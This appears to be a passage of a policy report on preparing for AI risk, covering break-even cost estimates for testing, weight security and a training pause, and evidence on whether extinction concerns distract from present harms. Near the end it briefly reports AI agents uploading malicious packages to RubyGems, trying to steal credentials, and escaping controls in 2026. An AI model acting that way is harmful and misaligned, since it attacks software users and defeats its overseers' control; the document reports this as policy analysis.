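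Narayanan and Kapoor call the first three groups "no regret" policies because they help whatever happens to AI. They admit that the fourth could make a superintelligent system harder to control, but they recommend pursuing it cautiously and being ready to change course. Their main reason is that concentrating control of powerful AI creates single points of failure. If thousands of products rely on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can attack them all, as worms did to computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

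*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* extends the case for resilience to less dramatic harms. AI companions and the delusions that flattering chatbots can encourage surprised most observers, while the widely predicted manipulation of elections by AI had not happened. Institutions that prepared only for predicted harms would have been unprepared for the ones that emerged.

The argument for the first three groups is strong. Restricting access to dangerous biological materials, for instance, helps against terrorists whether or not they use AI. But resilience requires survivors, so it cannot replace prevention if extinction is a real possibility. The fourth group's recommendation also depends on an unstated estimate of risk, because anyone who releases powerful models openly, knowing that this could make a superintelligence harder to control, must think the danger is small enough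 to accept.

### The costs of preparing too early and too late

People who expect powerful AI soon often argue that preparing too early does much less harm than preparing too late. Sarma and colleagues compare the two cases. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments are unprepared, the results could include dangerous systems without safeguards and rushed, badly made rules. If it arrives in 2050, governments that prepared in the 2020s will have paid early for experts and testing laboratories that are useful anyway.

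Preparing too early can do more harm than this suggests. Premature rules can favour large companies over start-ups, obstruct defensive uses of AI and discourage research, and nobody can count the inventions they prevent. These harms are easy to underestimate because they are spread out and delayed, whereas a disaster is vivid. Sarma and colleagues also note that the asymmetry argument can justify almost any amount of spending on safety if people take it far enough. This is the earlier problem of tiny probabilities, applied to policy.

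They recommend sorting policies by how much they depend on when transformative AI arrives. Government expertise, the capacity to test AI systems, tracking of their abilities and international forums are useful whether it arrives in 2030 or 2050. Aggressive safety requirements in the near term make sense only if it arrives soon, and a wait-and-see approach to jobs makes sense only if it arrives late. A government can adopt the first kind of policy now and should state openly what arrival date the others are based on.

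Policies also differ in the evidence that should trigger them. A model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a threat as soon as it exists, so security measures should respond to demonstrated abilities and assume the shorter of the plausible timelines. Help for workers can wait until there are measurable effects on jobs and wages, but governments need years to pass laws and build retraining programmes, so they have to set these up before they know whether they will use them.

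#### Triggers

Sarma and colleagues propose revising plans that assume slow progress if AI systems complete multiweek software projects or substantially automate more than half of AI research. Neither is remote, given that AI has a 66% chance of completing month-long software tasks by the end of 2028 in the illustrative forecast, and that Claude has a leading role in 26% of Anthropic's research tasks.

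They warn against tying these triggers to a fixed response. AI has passed professional examinations and saturated one difficult test after another, and policy did not change dramatically after any single milestone. People disagree about what each result means, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can foresee. These are fair objections to automatic action, but a trigger that requires no action is easy to ignore, so a government could at least commit to a formal review within, say, 60 days.

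A trigger also fails if nobody takes the measurement. In the same illustrative forecast, there is a 20% chance (66% × 30%) that an AI system will have the month-long ability by the deadline but nobody will have shown it.

### Testing, security and a pause

The table applies the break-even rule to three measures. In the moderate scenario, AI has a 5% chance over the next few years of causing an accident or attack that costs $1 trillion, an expected loss of $50 billion. The extreme scenario is a loss of $100 trillion. The last column shows how likely the extreme scenario must be for the measure to pay:

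extreme risk needed = (cost − moderate loss prevented) ÷ (extreme loss × share of extreme risk removed)

**All the inputs are illustrative.**

| Measure | Cost | Moderate loss prevented | Share of extreme risk removed | Extreme risk needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent testing of models | $2 billion | $5 billion | 5% | None |
| Security of model weights | $5 billion | $7.5 billion | 5% | None |
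| One-year pause in training the largest models | $500 billion | $5 billion | 20% | 2.5% |

**Independent testing** is worth its cost even if only the moderate scenario is counted. If it prevented only $1 billion of moderate losses, it would still be worth its cost as long as the extreme risk was above 0.02%. People who disagree about most other things tend to support it. Sarma and colleagues list it among the measures that are useful on any timeline, and Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubt the extreme scenarios, plan to turn their own system for testing AI agents into an early warning system. But testing reduces risk only if someone acts on the results, so the assumed 5% reduction could be too high where testers have no power to delay a release.

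**Security of model weights** means protecting the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run without the developer's safeguards. Basic protection is also worthwhile in the moderate scenario, because criminals could misuse a stolen model long before any model threatened humanity. Protection against the most capable foreign intelligence services would cost more. If it cost $20 billion and had the same benefits, the extreme risk would have to be at least 0.25% to justify it. The median superforecaster's estimate is above that, but a quarter of the AI experts gave estimates at or below it. Security also gives only temporary protection if another developer soon releases a similar model openly. Narayanan and Kapoor count the theft of a model among the shocks that society should be able to withstand, so they would not want defences to depend on secrecy alone.

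The case for a pause depends on the extreme scenario. A pause is worthwhile only if it reduces the extreme risk by at least 0.5 percentage points. At the median AI expert's estimate of 3%, it would have to remove about a sixth of the risk. At the median superforecaster's 0.38%, it would not be worthwhile even if it removed all of the risk. The value placed on the loss matters as much as its probability. If extinction is valued as a loss of $8 quadrillion, a pause would need to remove less than 2% of the risk to be worthwhile at 0.38%.

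A pause might also increase the risk, for instance if less careful developers ignored it and caught up. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a pause reduces the risk by a fifth and a 40% chance that it increases it by a tenth. The expected reduction is 8%, and the probability of a $100 trillion loss needed to justify the pause rises from 2.5% to 6.2%. Supporters of a pause therefore have to show both that the danger is real and that developers would comply.

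Preparing to pause if certain warnings appear is much cheaper than pausing now. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the warnings appear, and that they would appear in 80% of the cases where a catastrophe was coming. The expected cost falls to $50 billion, while the plan still removes 16% of the risk. The plan is worth its cost if the extreme risk is at least about 0.3%, and even the median superforecaster's estimate is higher than that. It needs tests that can detect the warnings and a way to stop training at several companies at once. If AI could become dangerous within weeks of the first warning, governments might not be able to stop training in time, and only an earlier pause would help.

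## Whether attention to extreme scenarios takes effort from present problems

Besides using money, a measure against an extreme scenario leaves problems such as fraud, discrimination and lost jobs worse if the officials, reporters and donors who work on it would otherwise have worked on those problems. The distraction claim is that this is happening with AI on a large scale. Critics have made the claim since 2023, usually without data, and their opponents have often denied it without data too.

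### The claim since 2023

On 28 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper about the harms of large language models. Its authors replied three days later through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). DAIR (2023) argues that the letter addresses none of the harms AI already causes, such as exploited workers, stolen data, floods of synthetic media and power concentrated in a few companies, and that "it is dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse." "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," said Margaret Mitchell, one of the authors, in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed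 campaign citing their research*.

In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) asked whether the danger was as pressing as a pandemic, the war in Ukraine or climate change. It argued that if the signatories thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should shut down their data centres at once.

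A *Nature* editorial that June told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), its two main complaints were that doomsday talk encourages nations to race for AI, which helps technology companies attract investment and resist regulation, and that it lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

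The 2026 versions are aimed at the heads of AI companies, several of whom called for slower development that September. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, finds the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, argues that executives present their products as superintelligent and lobby to police themselves so that courts will not hold them liable under existing laws.

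Critics make two different claims. One is that work on extreme scenarios leaves less time and money for present harms. The other is about who defines the problem. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* argues that the industry has set the terms of debate, so journalists believe insiders and put critics in the "sceptics box". This second claim could be true even if the amount of work on present harms never fell.

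The claim about quantity depends on four premises:

- Attention, money and political time are limited.
- Extreme scenarios take a large share of them.
- That share would otherwise go to present harms.
- Effort does more good on present harms, because they are easier to reduce.

### A limited budget that can still grow

Attention and money are limited overall, but extra attention to extinction could replace attention to sport or celebrity news, so the total given to AI can grow. Suppose a newspaper runs 100 stories about AI in a month, 40 of them on present harms and 5 on extinction. After a public scare, it runs 160 in a month, with 50 on present harms and 45 on extinction. The share of AI coverage about present harms has fallen from 40% to 31%, but readers get ten more stories about them.

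A useful measure therefore compares amounts of effort:

displacement rate = effort lost to present harms ÷ effort added on extreme cases

The rate of distraction is the number of hours of work on present harms lost for each extra hour of work on extreme scenarios, compared with what would have happened without that extra work. At a rate of 100%, every hour of work on extinction takes an hour from work on present harms. At zero, work on present harms is unaffected, and a negative rate means that concern about one danger of AI increases work on the others.

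### How large a share extreme scenarios take

Extreme scenarios seem to have drawn only a small share of public attention until recently. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that public searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the open letters of 2023 and the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots. According to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, international conferences in 2023 and 2024 focused on safety, but policymakers turned away from existential risk at the Paris summit in 2025.

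The share rose sharply in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His posts drew more than 100 million views, according to Ghaffary's *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explains that people inside AI companies are used to discussing a 10% chance of catastrophe, but outsiders heard the figure as a safety alarm, as they would if it came from an aircraft maker. Some politicians took up the cause, including Yassamin Ansari, a member of Congress, who says in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* that reining in AI companies and banning superintelligence should be Congress's "top priority".

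Extreme scenarios therefore received a small share of public attention in 2025 and a much larger one in autumn 2026. Most of the evidence on whether they distract from present problems predates this increase.

### Three experiments on public concern

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the most direct test of whether worry about extinction replaces worry about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

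Participants in three groups each read five headlines with short introductions. One group read only about existential threats, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect answers. Participants then rated statements about what AI was capable of causing, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

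The table shows how much the existential headlines changed the average rating. Results in bold remained statistically significant after adjustment for the number of hypotheses tested.

| What participants rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | **+0.28** | | **+0.25** |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | **+0.18** | | +0.12 |
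| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only one of the last three rows contains a negative number, whereas all three should if existential headlines distracted people. The 0.42-point fall in Study 2 is still a warning sign, because it narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (an adjusted P-value of 0.051 against 0.05). Study 3 did not reproduce it, and the P-value there implies a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a fall that large. However, the studies differed in ways that might matter. Study 2 included Britons, and its participants rated one statement of each kind, while those in Study 3 rated them all.

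In every group of Study 3, people considered AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and considered the immediate harms more likely. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that existential narratives raise concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about present harms.

This is good evidence about individual opinions over a short period, but it does not test what happens when issues compete for limited space, money or time. The experiment compared people who read headlines about extinction with people who read nothing. In a newspaper, a front-page story about extinction displaces another story, perhaps one about biased software. Participants also did not have to divide a budget or choose which bill to debate. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, similarly concludes that the finding weighs against distraction in individuals but leaves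 open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

Arvind Narayanan, co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*, responded to the study by saying publicly that he had been wrong about the distraction argument. He had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He also thought the campaigners who influence policy had not been distracted, because those worried about present harms and those worried about extreme ones had often benefited from each other's work, though they were generally unwilling to cooperate.

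### What moves people to act

Worry does not always lead to action. Trippenbach and colleagues tested which messages would make people sign a petition or contact a politician. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time.

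Messages about jobs had the highest average and those about children also did well, while those about existential risk had the lowest. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, although it placed fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Three messages per theme is a small sample, and one badly received message about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health.

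If, as this result suggests, talk of extinction barely mobilises people, it probably takes little public effort away from other causes, but it is also a poor way to win support for preventing extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues, who work in or with organisations concerned about AI risk, want campaigners to talk about jobs and children instead, and expect the resulting public pressure to help reduce severe risks too.

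However, the method makes people choose between messages, so it shows which message is more persuasive, not whether hearing one weakens the effect of another. It also measures what people found compelling rather than what they did. The response to Coxon a year later suggests that an insider's warning can attract far more attention than a tested slogan, though viewing a post takes much less effort than writing to a politician.

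### Money

The most detailed look at funding is a 2023 review by Grunewald, which Swoboda and colleagues use as evidence. It compared several indicators before and after the open letters of that spring. Donors continued to fund organisations that work on present harms. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, about four times as much per year. The same foundation gave DAIR $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023. That November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms.

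Search interest in most critics of present-day AI held steady or grew, and the critics gained social media followers at least as fast as before. Copyright was an exception. In Grunewald's statistical model, a rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk went with a fall of 0.3 in searches about copyright and a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League. These changes could have had other causes, and Grunewald considered each indicator weak on its own.

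These indicators rule out a sudden collapse in support for work on present harms, but not a slow decline. Foundations often plan grants many months ahead, so awards made in August 2023 are weak evidence about whether priorities began to change in March. Grants might also have grown faster if extreme scenarios had not competed for attention. The analysts also have sympathies in this dispute. Grunewald worked in AI governance and felt closer to the people worried about extreme risks, and one of Swoboda's co-authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter that started the dispute.

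Critics argue that talk of all-powerful AI increases companies' investment in the industry rather than reducing it. Funding for generative AI did grow nearly eightfold from 2022 to 2023, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues think the success of ChatGPT explains both the funding and the growing concern. Lennard notes that AI stocks fell during the warnings of September 2026, which does not fit the idea that such warnings are good advertising.

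### Legislation

Policymakers have kept making rules about present harms while debating extreme ones. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs, even though public concern about extinction had surged that spring. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content and vetoed the one bill aimed at catastrophic risks. In a single month of 2026, the state enacted laws on auditing AI systems and a ban on dismissals decided by AI alone.

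These examples refute the strict claim that a legislature can handle only one kind of risk at a time. They are weaker evidence against the moderate claim that attention to extreme scenarios takes some effort from present problems, since nobody knows how many more laws on present harms would have passed otherwise. California also has a large legislature and many technology companies, so smaller governments may find it harder to address both kinds of risk.

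The Bletchley Park summit is the critics' best example. Three of its four discussions of risk dealt with subjects connected to extreme scenarios, and one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing national and international bodies were better placed to deal with present harms. That division of labour is reasonable, but only if those bodies do their part.

If extreme scenarios were taking attention from present harms, those harms should have gained attention when governments lost interest in existential risk in 2025. But Trippenbach and colleagues describe US policy that year as favouring the technology industry and faster development over reducing risks. Attention had moved to promoting AI, which suggests that people worried about present harms and people worried about extreme ones compete less with each other than with those who want little regulation.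 This is only rough evidence, because it covers one year under one administration, and a different government might have acted differently.

#### Who defines the problem

Gebru's complaint about self-regulation needs separate evidence. Swoboda and colleagues reply that executives in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, have long dominated policy debates, usually by playing risks down. They also think deliberately frightening the public would be risky for a company because it makes strict laws more likely, and Ansari's demands fit that prediction.

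But demands for strict laws don't guarantee that they will pass, and companies can welcome public alarm while opposing particular bills. The critics would be right if the resulting rules let companies set their own standards or weakened existing liability. Their objection about expertise also still applies. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that talk of existential risk reflects the fears of wealthy people in rich countries and overlooks suffering elsewhere, and that even the usual list of immediate harms is a poor description of the situation in poorer countries.

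### Whether present harms are easier to reduce

Critics can name specific remedies for present harms. DAIR, for example, asks for laws that make companies label synthetic media, disclose their training data and model designs, and answer for what their products generate. Regulators can see whether such laws work and correct them, but nobody can check in the same way whether a measure has prevented an extinction.

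Present problems have this advantage to different degrees. A government can ban a kind of deepfake quickly, but nobody has a proven way to protect young workers from losing opportunities to AI. Some measures against extreme cases, such as protecting models from theft, are also fairly well understood. Money is not always better spent on the problem that is easier to reduce, because the benefit also depends on how much harm is at stake and how many others are already working on it.

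The distinction between present problems and extreme scenarios has also become less clear. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* describes an incident in which, according to the researchers who discovered it, OpenAI's agents uploaded about 2,000 malicious packages to RubyGems, a repository of shared code, and tried to steal credentials. OpenAI called the agents' actions "benign". An engineer who improves the controls on such agents is working on both a current security problem and loss of control, so it makes little sense to say the engineer is neglecting either.

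### The reverse complaint

Some people worried about extreme risks argue the opposite, that attention to present problems takes effort from preparing for severe ones. *The Nation* argues that after the agents' escapes in 2026, no one has an excuse for dismissing severe dangers. *Big Bang, Low Bar* calls *Nature*'s dismissal of those dangers close to reckless, because wrongly ignoring a catastrophe does far more harm than wrongly worrying about one.

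The same four premises apply, and limits on time and money are the same for both sides. Present harms take the larger share of public concern in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, and in 2024 Newsom acted on such harms while rejecting a bill about catastrophe. Brookings recommends that policymakers and researchers spend most of their time on more urgent risks. So until autumn 2026, the premise about a large share was more accurate for present harms than for extreme ones.

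The evidence that attention to present problems takes effort from extreme scenarios is just as weak. Newsom said he vetoed the catastrophe bill because it could hold back innovation and overlooked smaller, specialised models, not because deepfakes had used up his time. Hoes and Gilardi had one group read headlines about immediate harms, which could show whether such headlines reduce worry about extinction, but their article reports regression results only for existential headlines.

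The two complaints differ most on the fourth premise. People who fear a catastrophe accept that progress against it is hard to measure, but they point out that nobody could repair the damage afterwards. Whether that outweighs the advantages of working on present harms depends on how probable the catastrophe is and how far efforts to prevent it reduce the risk.

### Proposals to join the two agendas

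In *Bridging the Gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed that people focused on near-term AI risks and people focused on long-term ones cooperate without first settling their disagreement. They borrowed Sunstein's idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same decision for different reasons. In *Resolving the Battle of Short- vs. Long-Term AI Risks* (2023), Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher argued for separating the assessment of each risk from the politics of who benefits from discussing it. They warned that otherwise society might manage neither kind of risk. Brauner and Chan argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that solving AI's current problems could help prevent extinction.

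The opponents of 2023 already agreed on more than their language suggested. DAIR supported several of the open letter's recommendations, including tools that help people tell real media from synthetic. Other measures also serve both purposes:

| Measure | Use against present harms | Use against extreme cases |
|---|---|---|
| Independent testing | Finds discrimination and unsafe advice | Finds dangerous abilities and attempts to evade controls |
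| Mandatory incident reports | Identify products that injure people | Give early warning of agents that exceed their limits |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Helps staff report abuse of workers or data | Helps staff report neglected safety work |

*Big Bang, Low Bar* argues that limited resources are themselves a reason to cooperate, since separate specialists can duplicate work. Suppose a testing agency needs 20 working days to get access to a new model, 10 to test it for discrimination and 30 to test it for dangerous abilities. Two separate agencies would need 80 days in total, and a joint one 60. The joint agency saves a quarter of the time, but it still has to divide its effort between the two tests. If it makes the test for dangerous abilities ten days longer, it will test fewer models for discrimination.

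Reducing present harms can conflict with preventing catastrophe even when money is plentiful. DAIR wants companies to disclose how they design their models, which would help outsiders find faults but could also help others copy a dangerous system. Disclosing only to a regulator would reduce that danger but shut out the independent researchers who have found many of the present harms. Laws against catastrophe tend to cover only the largest models, so they can miss a small program that rejects job applicants unfairly. Swoboda and colleagues, who mostly reject the distraction claim, note that removing biased and toxic text from training data may be a priority for someone concerned with present harms but would achieve nothing on some views of existential risk.

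A joint agenda is therefore most convincing for testing, reporting and enforcement, where both camps need the same staff and legal powers. When deciding how open models should be or which to regulate, people will still have to choose which risk to accept more of.

### Evidence that would settle the question

Researchers can measure the displacement rate for funders. Suppose a group of foundations would have given $40 million to work on present harms, but gives $34 million after adding $20 million for extreme risks. The displacement rate is $6 million ÷ $20 million, or 30%. The $40 million is hard to determine because nobody observes what would have happened. Researchers could estimate it from similar foundations that did not start funding work on extreme risks, if both groups' grants had been growing at the same pace beforehand. They would need several years of grant records, sorted by purpose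 under rules fixed in advance.

Researchers could also use the surge of attention in September 2026 to study news coverage. They could count stories about present harms in the weeks before and after Coxon's resignation, and check whether outlets that covered the resignation heavily cut those stories more than others did. An experiment could fill the gap in Hoes and Gilardi's design by giving editors a limited number of story slots, or participants a fixed sum to divide between causes.

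Legislators could test the distraction claim by examining committee hours, bills passed and the budgets of enforcement agencies. If hearings on superintelligence replace hearings on workplace surveillance, and no other committee holds those, the claim is true of that legislature. They could test the claim about who defines the problem by comparing the witnesses with the people AI affects, and by checking whether new safety laws preserve the right to sue under older laws.

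Even if the displacement rate were 100%, funders could judge whether the money had gone to the wrong cause only by comparing what work on present problems had lost with the reduction in risk they expected from work on extreme cases. Grunewald came to think that the two camps should argue directly about the size of the risks, because people who agreed on that would have little left to dispute about distraction.
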